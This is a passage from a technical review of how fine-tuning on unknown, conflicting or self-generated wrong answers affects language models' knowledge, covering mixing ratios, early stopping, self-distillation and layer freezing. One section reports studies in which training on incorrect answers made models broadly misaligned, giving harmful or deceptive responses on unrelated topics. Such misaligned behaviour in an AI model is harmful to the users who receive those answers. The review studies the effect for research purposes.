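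*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for nearly the opposite weighting. It claims that full-strength updates on questions a model has already mastered add noise and slow down learning on the rest, so the mastered questions should count for less. KaFT gives the best-known questions full weight throughout. Its own group experiment gives some reason to doubt that choice, since three of the four models learned more from the mostly known group than from the best-known one. The two positions are compatible if the most useful examples lie in the middle, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this by lowering the weight of the best-known questions.

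## Mixing experiment: correct answers against the model's own wrong answers

The KaFT baseline that trains a model on its own wrong answers comes from Ren and colleagues, who started this line of work in 2024. They used LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B, which are now old models.

### Three training sets of equal size

Ren and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. They prompted a base model with five solved questions and counted its answer only if its confidence exceeded 0.5. A model guessing among four options will rarely be that confident, so the missed questions are mostly ones where the model had a firm wrong answer, although a strong preference for one letter could also pass the threshold.

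For each model and subject, they built three sets of the same size, between 534 and 2,518 questions:

- **Known:** questions the base model answers correctly.
- **Corrected:** questions it misses, with the correct answers.
- **Own-error:** the same missed questions, with the base model's own wrong answers.

(Their names for these are harmonious, incompatible and self-aligning.) Every answer came with an explanation. They also mixed in an equal proportion of general instructions, because training only on exam questions might make a model collapse. After three passes over the data, they tested the models on held-out questions from the same source, on MMLU questions in the same subject, and on MMLU questions in other subjects. These are the averages over the four subjects and three tests, in percent:

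| Model | Corrected | Own-error | Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32.48 | 35.74 | 41.55 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 36.37 | 48.27 | 51.98 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 54.67 | 60.58 | 62.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.91 | 46.19 | 53.38 |

The known set beat the corrected set by 11.3 points on the same source, 14.6 on the same subject in MMLU and 10.2 on other subjects. (The paper gives 14.57 for other subjects, but its rows average 10.24.) The own-error set also beat the corrected set, by 5.3, 9.8 and 7.0 points respectively, even though every exam answer in it was false. It lost in only 3 of 48 comparisons.

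Mistral-7B's results on MMLU history show how large the damage can be. The model scored 67.74% after training on the known set, 50.11% after the own-error set and 29.35% after the corrected set. The lowest score is 273 correct answers out of 930, while blind guessing would get 25%, or about 233, plus or minus 13. Training on correct answers to 838 history questions left the model only slightly better than guessing. The 838 false answers can't have taught it much history either, so the gap between the own-error and corrected scores most likely reflects how much existing knowledge the model kept or could still use.

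These comparisons are between trained models, so they rank the three sets but don't show that training on any of them improved the base model.

### Who wrote the explanations

The own-error and corrected sets differ in their explanations as well as their answers. Ren and colleagues had the base model write the explanations for wrong answers and took those for correct answers from the medical dataset or GPT-3.5. The loss covers both the explanation and the chosen option, and the explanation has far more tokens. Some of the own-error set's advantage could therefore come from the base model's own prose, which is easier for it to fit.

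This difference can matter a lot even when every answer is correct. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 92.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, before fine-tuning. Training on the dataset's original solutions lowered its score to 83.09%, while training on correct solutions the model wrote itself raised it to 94.62%. The 11.5-point gap between the two fine-tuned models is larger than the average advantage of the own-error set.

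Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, came closer to separating authorship from correctness. They trained Gemma-2-2B on different sets of GSM8K solutions. It scored 29% with correct human solutions, 38% with solutions from the larger Gemma-2-27B that had correct final answers, and 40% with solutions from the larger model that had wrong final answers. However, many of the wrong-answer solutions were mostly sound. Of ten they inspected, six had only minor problems.

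They then had Gemma-2-27B write thoroughly flawed solutions to competition math problems and mixed these with its good ones. Gemma-2-2B's best accuracy fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Training on human solutions gave 17%. The initial training loss was nearly the same for all the sets Gemma-2-27B wrote, so the decline came from the errors rather than from some sets being less familiar to Gemma-2-2B.

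That makes me doubt that the own-error set did well because familiar falsehoods are good training material. The test isn't decisive, because the flawed solutions came from a stronger model and were not Gemma-2-2B's own mistakes. A better control for Ren and colleagues' experiment would have the base model write explanations for the correct answers too.

The known set's advantage over the corrected set doesn't have this problem, since outside sources explained the answers in both. But the two sets contain different questions, and the ones the model missed are probably harder and more likely to have faulty answer keys.

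### Putting the missing fact in the prompt

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the harm comes from the missed questions themselves or from having to learn their answers. They asked GPT-3.5 to write a short piece of evidence for each question in the corrected set, clear enough for a layperson to find the answer. They then added this evidence to the training prompts but not to the test prompts.

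This raised the overall average by 8.2 points on LLaMA-2-7B, 9.5 on LLaMA-2-13B and 4.0 on Mistral-7B. With the evidence, the models recovered about 90%, 61% and 26% of the loss, respectively, measured as the gap between the corrected and known sets.

Without the evidence, a model can reduce its loss on a missed question only by changing what it recalls or memorizing the example. When the prompt includes the evidence, the model can read the answer there, so training mostly teaches it the task's format. The improvement suggests that missed questions are much less harmful when a model doesn't have to store their answers in its weights.

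A difference between the paper's training templates weakens this conclusion. The template for ordinary training includes an explanation after the answer, while the one for training with evidence has only the answer. If the runs followed these templates, the models trained with evidence also had far less unfamiliar text to imitate.

The own-error set still did better than correct answers with evidence, by 2.4 points on LLaMA-2-13B and 4.3 points on Mistral-7B. Avoiding the need to learn new facts is therefore unlikely to fully explain the own-error set's good results.

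### Mixing the two kinds of answer

To test whether agreement with the base model is all that matters, Ren and colleagues varied the share of missed questions that had the base model's own answer from 0 to 1, and gave the rest the correct answer. If agreement were all that mattered, the own-error set would be the best way to train on missed questions. The experiment took 72 training runs, covering three models, four subjects and six ratios.

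The highest scores usually came from a mixture, but the best ratio varied with the model and subject, and the study doesn't recommend a particular one. The corrected set (a ratio of 0) did poorly, and a ratio of 1 was not reliably the best.

Ren and colleagues explain this by how far training moves a model's answer probabilities. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options:

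$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Their comparison is between the trained model, tested without solved examples, and the base model, tested with them:

| Model | Corrected only | Own-error only | Best-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
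| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In their account, training on correct answers to questions the model missed pushes it away from what it knew. Training only on its own answers makes it too certain, turning a fairly smooth distribution into a sharp one. Mixing the two kinds of answers balances these effects and keeps the model closest to where it started.

The best-scoring models have the smallest divergences, but the other two columns fit this pattern less well. For both LLaMA models, the own-error version diverges more from the base model than the corrected version does, yet it scores higher on average, so divergence alone can't predict accuracy.

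This is partly because KL divergence responds to changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If training changes these to 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, the divergence is 0.67 but the model still chooses the first option. If training only swaps the top two probabilities, the divergence is 0.03 but the answer changes. Because sharpening alone leaves the answer the same, it would not lower accuracy, so it doesn't fully explain why a ratio of 1 often falls short.

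A simpler mechanism could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose a model can't tell which missed questions have their original answers and gives its preferred option the same probability $q$ on all of them. If that option is the given answer in a share $r$ of the examples, and the other three options are equally common in the rest, the average loss on the chosen option is

$$-r\log q-(1-r)\log\frac{1-q}{3}$$

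This is lowest at $q=r$. A model trained only on corrected answers learns to avoid its first choice, the rule that might explain Qwen1.5-7B's below-chance score in the KaFT study. Training only on its own answers makes it certain of that choice. A mixture leaves its confidence roughly unchanged if $r$ is close to its initial confidence. The false answers may therefore help mainly by stopping the model from learning that its first choice is always wrong. Questions the model already answers correctly could do the same without teaching it anything false.

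Ren and colleagues also compared 96 trained models, including extra runs at ratios of 0.05 and 0.1, to see whether models that ranked the options more like the base model scored higher. After controlling for the base model's accuracy, the correlations between ranking similarity and score were 0.43 to 0.57 across the three kinds of test. They were 0.78 to 0.82 for Mistral-7B but only 0.19 to 0.27 for LLaMA-2-7B, which was too weak to distinguish from zero.

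They conclude that preserving a model's knowledge is the essence of good instruction tuning. The correlation is weak support for such a strong claim. Suppose a base model gets 60% of a four-option multiple-choice test right. A trained model that keeps all the base model's answers also scores 60%, while one reduced to guessing agrees with the base model about a quarter of the time and scores about 25%. In this example, agreement and accuracy fall together whatever caused the damage.

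### Keeping, discarding and relabeling are different choices

This mixing experiment can't be used to determine what fraction of conflicting examples to keep. With 1,000 missed questions and a ratio of 0.5, the model trains on 500 correct answers and 500 false ones. A developer who discarded half of the conflicting examples would keep 500 correct answers and either leave out the other 500 examples or replace them with 500 other questions.

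If the mixture beats 1,000 correct answers, the false answers may have helped, or 500 conflicting answers may do less damage than 1,000. The experiment doesn't include the two runs needed to separate these explanations: one with the 500 correct answers alone and one that adds 500 known questions to them.

Comparing the known and corrected sets is closer to a real filtering decision, because it replaces conflicting examples with familiar ones while keeping the set size fixed. But it covers only the two extremes. In KaFT's experiment, adding a minority of missed questions to a larger set of better-known ones did far less harm than training on missed questions alone, and the same could be true here.

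### The cost of training on errors

Relabeling also trains the model to repeat its mistakes. In the hospital example, the model would practice recommending the old dose and explaining why it is right. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) raises a similar concern about a model that reasons about audio. Wrong reasoning sampled from that model already had a low loss, 0.767 per token compared with 2.173 for correct reasoning from an existing dataset. Training on the wrong reasoning would therefore teach the model little and might reinforce its errors. A safer way to match a model's knowledge is to keep only the true claims it can recall, as *Stick to What You Know* does for long answers.

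Training on false answers can also affect a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in fields including health, law and math. In every case, the model became broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful or deceptive responses well outside its training topic.

Whether this would happen with a model's own errors may depend on whether the model believes them. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, asked a model for deliberately wrong answers, had it make them progressively worse, and trained Qwen3.6-27B on the results. In math, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. The trained models stated the false answers but still favored the true ones in multiple-choice tests. GPT-4o fits this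 pattern less well, since subtle errors misaligned it slightly more than obvious ones.

If disbelief causes the problem, the own-error set should be fairly safe, because the base model gave those answers confidently and sincerely. *Knowingly Wrong* did not test this. By the same reasoning, the corrected set may be risky, because its answers are true but contradict the model's beliefs. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a genuine update can look like a falsehood to a model that still believes the old fact. They implanted only false facts, so the risk from true ones is an extrapolation.

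Their results suggest that the hospital could reduce the risk of misalignment by training the model on the reasons for the new dose and its consequences, as well as the number. They taught the model 12 false facts in two ways, either by telling it to assert the fact or by describing a coherent world in which the fact was true. The second approach caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12.

There is little good evidence on how many errors a dataset can tolerate. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with between 10% and 90% correct answers, and report that performance recovered at about 50% correct. But they describe the effect of 10–25% incorrect data as dramatic in one place and insignificant in another. Their 100% point is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so it can't show the effect of training on a fully correct dataset.

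### Later tests of staying close to the base model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides the best later support for Ren and colleagues' account. It found that the KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot on other tasks. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models.

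In the image experiment, a network had to report whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind, so many sets of labels were equally accurate. Training on the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions caused less forgetting than any other method tested, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. This supports choosing the most familiar of the correct answers, which is much safer to recommend than choosing a familiar wrong one.

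*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on familiar answers is not enough to prevent forgetting. Models trained only on correct answers sampled from the initial model still forgot a great deal. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass, so that the data kept up with the changing model, greatly reduced forgetting. The link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in the paper's experiments.

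A training penalty can also limit drift without changing the answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first trained a model briefly on facts it knew, to teach it the question format. They then added unknown facts and penalized the model for moving away from its earlier output probabilities. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary SFT. The model still learned the new facts almost as well, ending within 1.5 points of ordinary SFT.

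A penalty of this kind doesn't always work. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on whole documents, including news-style passages that contradicted what the models had already learned. Scores in instruction following, math and coding fell about as much with a KL penalty as under ordinary fine-tuning. They had more success training the model to match a frozen copy's predictions for the next sentence, when only the copy was given the earlier part of the document. With this method, Qwen-2.5-7B lost less than 5 points in both instruction following and math, compared with nearly 15 and over 25 respectively under ordinary fine-tuning.

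Ren and colleagues put the missing fact in the prompt so that the model would not have to learn it, whereas this method uses a similar prompt to teach the fact. Its results, together with those of Kaplan and colleagues, count against Ren and colleagues' broader conclusion that fine-tuning gains little from teaching facts that conflict with a model's knowledge. Much of the damage Ren and colleagues measured may come from how ordinary SFT teaches those facts.

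## Controlled experiments with facts the model does not know

Short factual questions don't require most of the reasoning that medical exam questions do, so they test more directly what happens when a model trains on facts it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues ran the original experiment of this kind on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. Unknown facts did almost no damage if training stopped early, but a lot if it continued.

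### Four categories of fact

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on Wikidata entries. Using the base model's 170 answers to each question (10 most probable and 160 sampled), Gekhman and colleagues sorted 81,700 training questions into four categories:

| Category | 10 most probable answers | 160 sampled answers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always known | All correct | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
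| Sometimes known | 1 to 9 correct | Any result | 25% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Rarely known | None correct | At least 1 correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 34% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

(Their names for these are HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown, WeaklyKnown and Unknown.)

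They decided against using invented facts because a false birthplace for a real person, for example, would often contradict something the model already knows, which is different from teaching it something new. Their results therefore mostly apply to facts the model does not know, not to facts that conflict with its knowledge.

The unknown category seems fairly reliable. After fine-tuning, the models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. The scoring required an exact match, which is strict, but when the researchers checked 100 answers marked wrong, 90 really were wrong.

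### Late fitting and late harm

Every training set had 6,142 questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown examples from 0 to 100%, kept the balance between kinds constant, and trained for 50 passes over the data. They also kept the test set's subjects and answers out of training. Training therefore could not teach the model the test answers, so a lower score means the model made worse use of what it already knew.

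The model took much longer to fit the unknown examples than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had fitted all the examples. When half the training examples were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes.

With early stopping, deleting the unknown examples from each training set without replacing them made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, models trained on the filtered sets were more accurate than those trained on the full sets, and the gap was larger when the full set had contained a larger share of unknown examples. The models trained on filtered sets also lost very little accuracy between the early peak and the 50th pass, so long training does little harm by itself.

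Training on unknown facts also made the model less accurate on kinds of fact that were not in the training data. Accuracy fell by up to 14 points on the 12 trained kinds and by up to 6 points on seven others. For example, training on unknown locations could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

### A formula for the harm

Gekhman and colleagues summarized all these runs with a linear formula for test accuracy, in percent:

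$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the number of known examples the model has fitted so far, divided by the size of the training set, and $u$ is the corresponding fraction for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown and the model has fitted 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, then $k = 0.45$ and $u = 0.05$, and the formula gives 39.8%. Once the model has fitted everything, $k$ and $u$ are both 0.5 and the formula gives 36.4%.

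The formula predicts a fall of 3.4 points, close to the measured 4.2, but the predicted values before and after the fall are both more than 2 points too low. Even if the model fitted every known example and no unknown ones, the formula would predict only 40.6%, below the measured peak of 43.0%. It explains 86% of the variation between measurements, so it is a decent summary of them, but it isn't reliable for predicting a single run.

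The formula also can't show whether keeping a few unknown examples is better than keeping none. It is linear, so its best value is always at one end of the range, and it would miss a peak in the middle. The removal test can't show this either, because it compares only retained fractions of 0 and 1. Since $k$ and $u$ both rise during training, the formula alone can't prove that fitting unknown examples causes the harm. The stability of the filtered runs is better evidence that it does. The formula applies only when $k$ and $u$ are between 0 and 1, so it can't be used to predict the effect of adding more data.

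### The cost of filtering too strictly

The researchers also trained on one category at a time, again with 6,142 questions, and compared the results with a natural mix of all four:

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | Always-known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
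| Rarely known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

Training on sometimes-known facts worked best, much as training on mostly known medical questions did for three of the four models in the KaFT study. Most of the advantage over training on always-known facts came from sometimes-known test questions, where accuracy with early stopping was 69.9%, compared with 60.1% for always-known facts. Training on facts that a model can recall only under some prompts seems to help it recall other such facts.

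With early stopping, training on the natural mix worked as well as training on the sometimes-known facts, although about a third of the mix was unknown. It also scored 3 points higher than training on the always-known facts. A developer who keeps only what the model reliably knows may therefore end up with a worse model than one who doesn't filter.

After 50 training passes on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the always-known test questions, which cover facts it had recalled under all ten prompts before training.

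Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown examples in the half-unknown set with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Relabeling therefore reduced correct answers from 43 to 36 per 100 questions, and wrong answers from 57 to 22. Accuracy on answered questions was the same after 50 passes, so relabeling also removed most of the harm from long training. Relabeling suits a model for which a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

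### Replication on newer models

The original experiment used a single model. Kaplan and colleagues repeated it in 2026 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on 8,000 always-known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other always-known facts.

The smallest model learned the question format in one or two passes, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, its accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with the unknown facts, 11 to 12 points lower than without them.

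Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less well. On sometimes-known facts, it fell from about 64% to 43% for the smallest model and by 18 to 19 points for the larger ones.

Rarely known facts showed the opposite pattern. The smallest model's accuracy on these started at 15–17% and stayed at about 14% when it was trained on the mixed set, but dropped to 4–5% when it was trained only on always-known facts. Similarly, with early stopping, Gekhman and colleagues' model answered 9.0% of rarely known test questions correctly after training on always-known facts and 14.1% after training on the natural mix. Strict filtering seems to make weak knowledge harder to recall, perhaps because the model is trained only on facts it already recalls easily.

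### Where early stopping fails

Early stopping works because it ends training before the model has fitted the unknown facts, so it does not help a developer who wants the model to learn them. It can also fail to prevent damage.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of that group and tested it on the other half. When all the birth years in the fine-tuning set were those of unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on the birth years of familiar people was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when all the training facts were known. Averaged over the four kinds of fact, the model lost 52% of its accuracy on the kind that was unfamiliar in fine-tuning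 after one pass through the data, and 54% after three.

Gekhman and colleagues spread the unknown examples evenly, so every kind of fact still had some known examples, except in the fully unknown set. To test whether those known examples matter, Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts of one kind with unknown ones, and either kept or deleted the remaining known facts of that kind. Deleting them made accuracy fall much faster, even when there were few unknown facts. Some of that difference may come from having less practice with that kind of question, and a run with no questions of that kind would measure how much.

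A low overall share of unknown examples can therefore mislead. If only 5% of a dataset's examples are unknown to the model, but they include every question about drug interactions, the model may lose much of what it knew about drug interactions. Developers should check the share of unknown examples within each kind of fact.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also found early damage. They trained a small model (44 million parameters) on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred updates, it lost much of what it knew about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. These runs had no good early stopping point because the model had no new format to learn and all the fine-tuning data was unfamiliar.

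The same model could learn more about people it had already seen. In a variant where 8,000 of the 128,000 people appeared more often than the rest, it recalled about half of the facts about the other 120,000. Fine-tuning on people from the original training data raised this to almost 70% without the sudden loss. This is a good reason not to discard examples merely because a model often gets them wrong. Some may contain facts it has partly learned, which seem much safer to train on than new ones.

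### Mixing in known facts

Zucchet and colleagues also tried replay, which mixes old training data into the fine-tuning set. Replay reduced the final loss of old knowledge and helped the model recover what it had lost, but didn't prevent the initial drop.

The timing of the known facts matters as well as their number. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of all the training data. At 20%, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together in the same proportions worked less well, even at 5%.

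Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, measured what known facts cost in new learning. They used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 3,000 unknown facts, adding no, one or ten always-known facts for each. They then sorted 21,036 questions by how reliably the model answered them and counted how many had moved to a lower category. For 3,000 unknown facts, the results were:

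| Known facts added per unknown fact | New facts learned | Questions the model answered less reliably |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 23.5% |
| 1 | 92% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 48% | 14.9% |

Adding ten known facts per unknown fact protected the most knowledge, but the model learned only half of the new facts in ten training passes and scored worse on MMLU. Adding one known fact per unknown fact looks better if the new facts matter.

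Training on just ten unknown facts still made the model less reliable on 24.5% of the questions, a slightly larger share than after training on 3,000. The model began to overuse a few answers, such as the French town of Alençon, which it gave 9,393 times. Pletenev and colleagues used a high learning rate, so a lower one might do less damage.

### Self-distillation

When Kaplan and colleagues penalized a model for drifting from its earlier predictions, they used a method called self-distillation. It has three steps:

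1. Train the base model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy of the model.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions.

The loss in the third step is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q^{(\tau)} \,\|\, P^{(\tau)}\big)$$

where $Q$ contains the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token and $P$ the current model's, with the divergence averaged over tokens. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature $\tau$ changes how sharp both distributions are before the comparison. At $\tau = 0.5$, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Kaplan and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

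A model can learn a fact even while a penalty pulls it toward a copy that lacks that fact, as the simpler case of $\lambda = \tau = 1$ shows. If the copy gives the correct token a probability of $q$, the total loss on that token is lowest when the current model gives it $(1+q)/2$ and halves the copy's probability for every other token. Suppose the copy gives a probability of 0.5 that an unfamiliar town is in Italy, 0.3 for Spain, 0.1 for Greece and 0.1 for elsewhere. If the training answer is Greece, the best probabilities are 0.55 for Greece, 0.25 for Italy, 0.15 for Spain and 0.05 for the rest. Greece is now the most likely answer, but the ratios between the other probabilities are unchanged. Ordinary SFT would keep pushing Greece toward 1 and everything else toward 0.

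Using a copy from before the first pass slowed learning, because that copy had not learned the question format. Copies from later passes protected existing knowledge less, since they had already lost some of it. In a related experiment, applying the penalty only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help.

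### Freezing parts of the model

When the new facts are unwanted, a developer can instead restrict which parameters training may change. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which seem to store many of the facts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percent:

| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts |
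|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| LoRA (best setting) | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| All parameters, unknown facts removed | – | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers had nearly the same effect as removing the unknown facts. The model learned the task, but almost none of the new facts. It is a kind of filtering that doesn't require anyone to find the unknown examples first. (One passage in the paper's appendix states that training all the attention layers is not enough and that only a single type of attention matrix should change. The paper's own results contradict this, since training single types gave between 90.1% and 92.7%.)

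LoRA helped a little, but much less than self-distillation. The KaFT experiments all used LoRA, so they may understate how much harm the questions the model missed most often would do if training changed every parameter.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

Few real datasets consist of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-tuning dataset. They tested its memory with 229 questions about facts it had known beforehand. Another language model compared its responses to 200 instructions with reference answers:

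| Method | Responses preferred over the reference | Known facts after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Both methods protected the model's knowledge, and self-distillation did so without making its responses worse. But the test is small. The model trained with ordinary SFT answered 6 fewer questions correctly than the base model and 13 fewer than the self-distilled model. The base model's preference score also varied between 37.8% and 39.8% across repeated evaluations.

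The results also show a practical problem with early stopping. Under ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts fell from 86.9% after the third pass to 80.3% after the fourth. The model's responses were best after the fourth pass, but stopping there would not have prevented most of the forgetting. Gekhman and colleagues had warned that early stopping may work less well when a dataset combines tasks with different best stopping points.

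### Interference between similar facts

Kaplan and colleagues then looked at why learning new facts lowers a model's accuracy on old ones. They taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After a million new facts, accuracy on known places had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with random identifiers.

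They also made names that were partly realistic, and compared the base model's internal representation of each kind with those of real cities:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

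The more a new name resembled a real city's name, the more the model forgot. Replacing the countries with invented names or random labels made little difference.

To explain this, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a memory that links a vector for each name (the key) to a vector for its answer. Training on a new fact $j$ changes the score that the model gives to answer $y$ for an old name $h$ by

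$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the vector for answer $y$, $u_{a_j}$ is the vector for the new fact's answer, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The vectors $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the keys of the new and old names. If Bergadena and Milan have similar keys, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. The model gives the wrong country for Milan once Greece scores higher than Italy.

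This fits the order of the rows in the table, but a rough calculation shows the theory's limits. In the theory, the total disturbance grows with the sum of the squared similarities over all new facts. Based on the similarities in the table, that sum is about 200,000 for a million random identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 realistic names. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, yet they lower the score by at most 4 points, while the realistic names lower it by 10. Raw similarity probably overstates how much the identifiers interfere. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and it is not suited to predicting how many facts are safe to add.

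Another explanation for the harm is that unknown examples teach a model to answer whether or not it knows. Gekhman and colleagues favored this explanation because the harm spread to other kinds of questions. The results with random identifiers are evidence against it, since those examples also required the model to give answers it didn't know and did little harm. But the model could have learned to guess only when it sees a strange identifier, so both explanations may be partly right.

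Researchers also disagree about where in the model the damage happens. Dang and colleagues found that attention to the names in a question fell in models trained on unknown facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed stable, and they reproduced the damage in a small network with no attention layers. The freezing experiment fits Zucchet's result better, because training only the feed-forward layers caused the full damage.

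### What this means for filtering

If a developer doesn't need the new facts, early stopping is usually the easiest option to try first. It needs only a held-out test, whereas sorting the EntityQuestions data took over 15 million model answers. The test should include facts the model already knows from every area the developer wants to protect, because the model's score on the new task can keep rising while it forgets those facts.

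Filtering is more useful when training must run for a long time or when a whole kind of fact is unfamiliar. The results for sometimes-known and rarely known facts suggest removing only examples that the model never answers correctly. Even this rule can be too crude for long answers, because one answer may combine known and unknown claims. *Stick to What You Know* cites a controlled study that found the same kind of harm at the level of individual claims.

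If the new facts are the purpose of the training, the developer should keep them and protect the rest of the model's knowledge in other ways. For the hospital with a new dosing guideline, the model already knows the drug's name, so the new dose will interfere strongly with the old one, as the hospital wants. But the model's answers about doses for similar drugs may change too. Self-distillation should reduce this risk, and so should adding correct examples about related drugs and saving some of them for the end of training. None of these experiments tested replacing an outdated fact, so the hospital would need to check the model's answers about related drugs' doses before and after training.

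## Experiments and theory on hard problems and the amount of data

In the fact-learning experiments, the unknown examples did harm with little benefit to offset it, because they could not supply the answers to the test questions. Learning one drug's new dose, for example, doesn't help a model give the dose of the next drug. A hard problem may teach a method that does help on the test, such as computing a risk score from a patient's notes, where the same steps apply to every later patient. It can therefore be worth keeping even if the base model gets it wrong as often as it does an unknown fact, provided there are enough similar problems for the model to learn the method and not just the individual solutions.

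### Easy, medium and hard thirds

Some researchers recommend fine-tuning on hard examples, others on easy ones and others on those in between. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to find out why they disagree. They sorted three datasets of worked solutions by length, split each into equal thirds, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one third at a time. These are its scores in percent, on Math500 for the math datasets and on MMLU for the science one:

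| Dataset | Easy (shortest solutions) | Medium | Hard (longest solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, 94,000 examples | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath, 200,000 examples | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience, 200,000 examples | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

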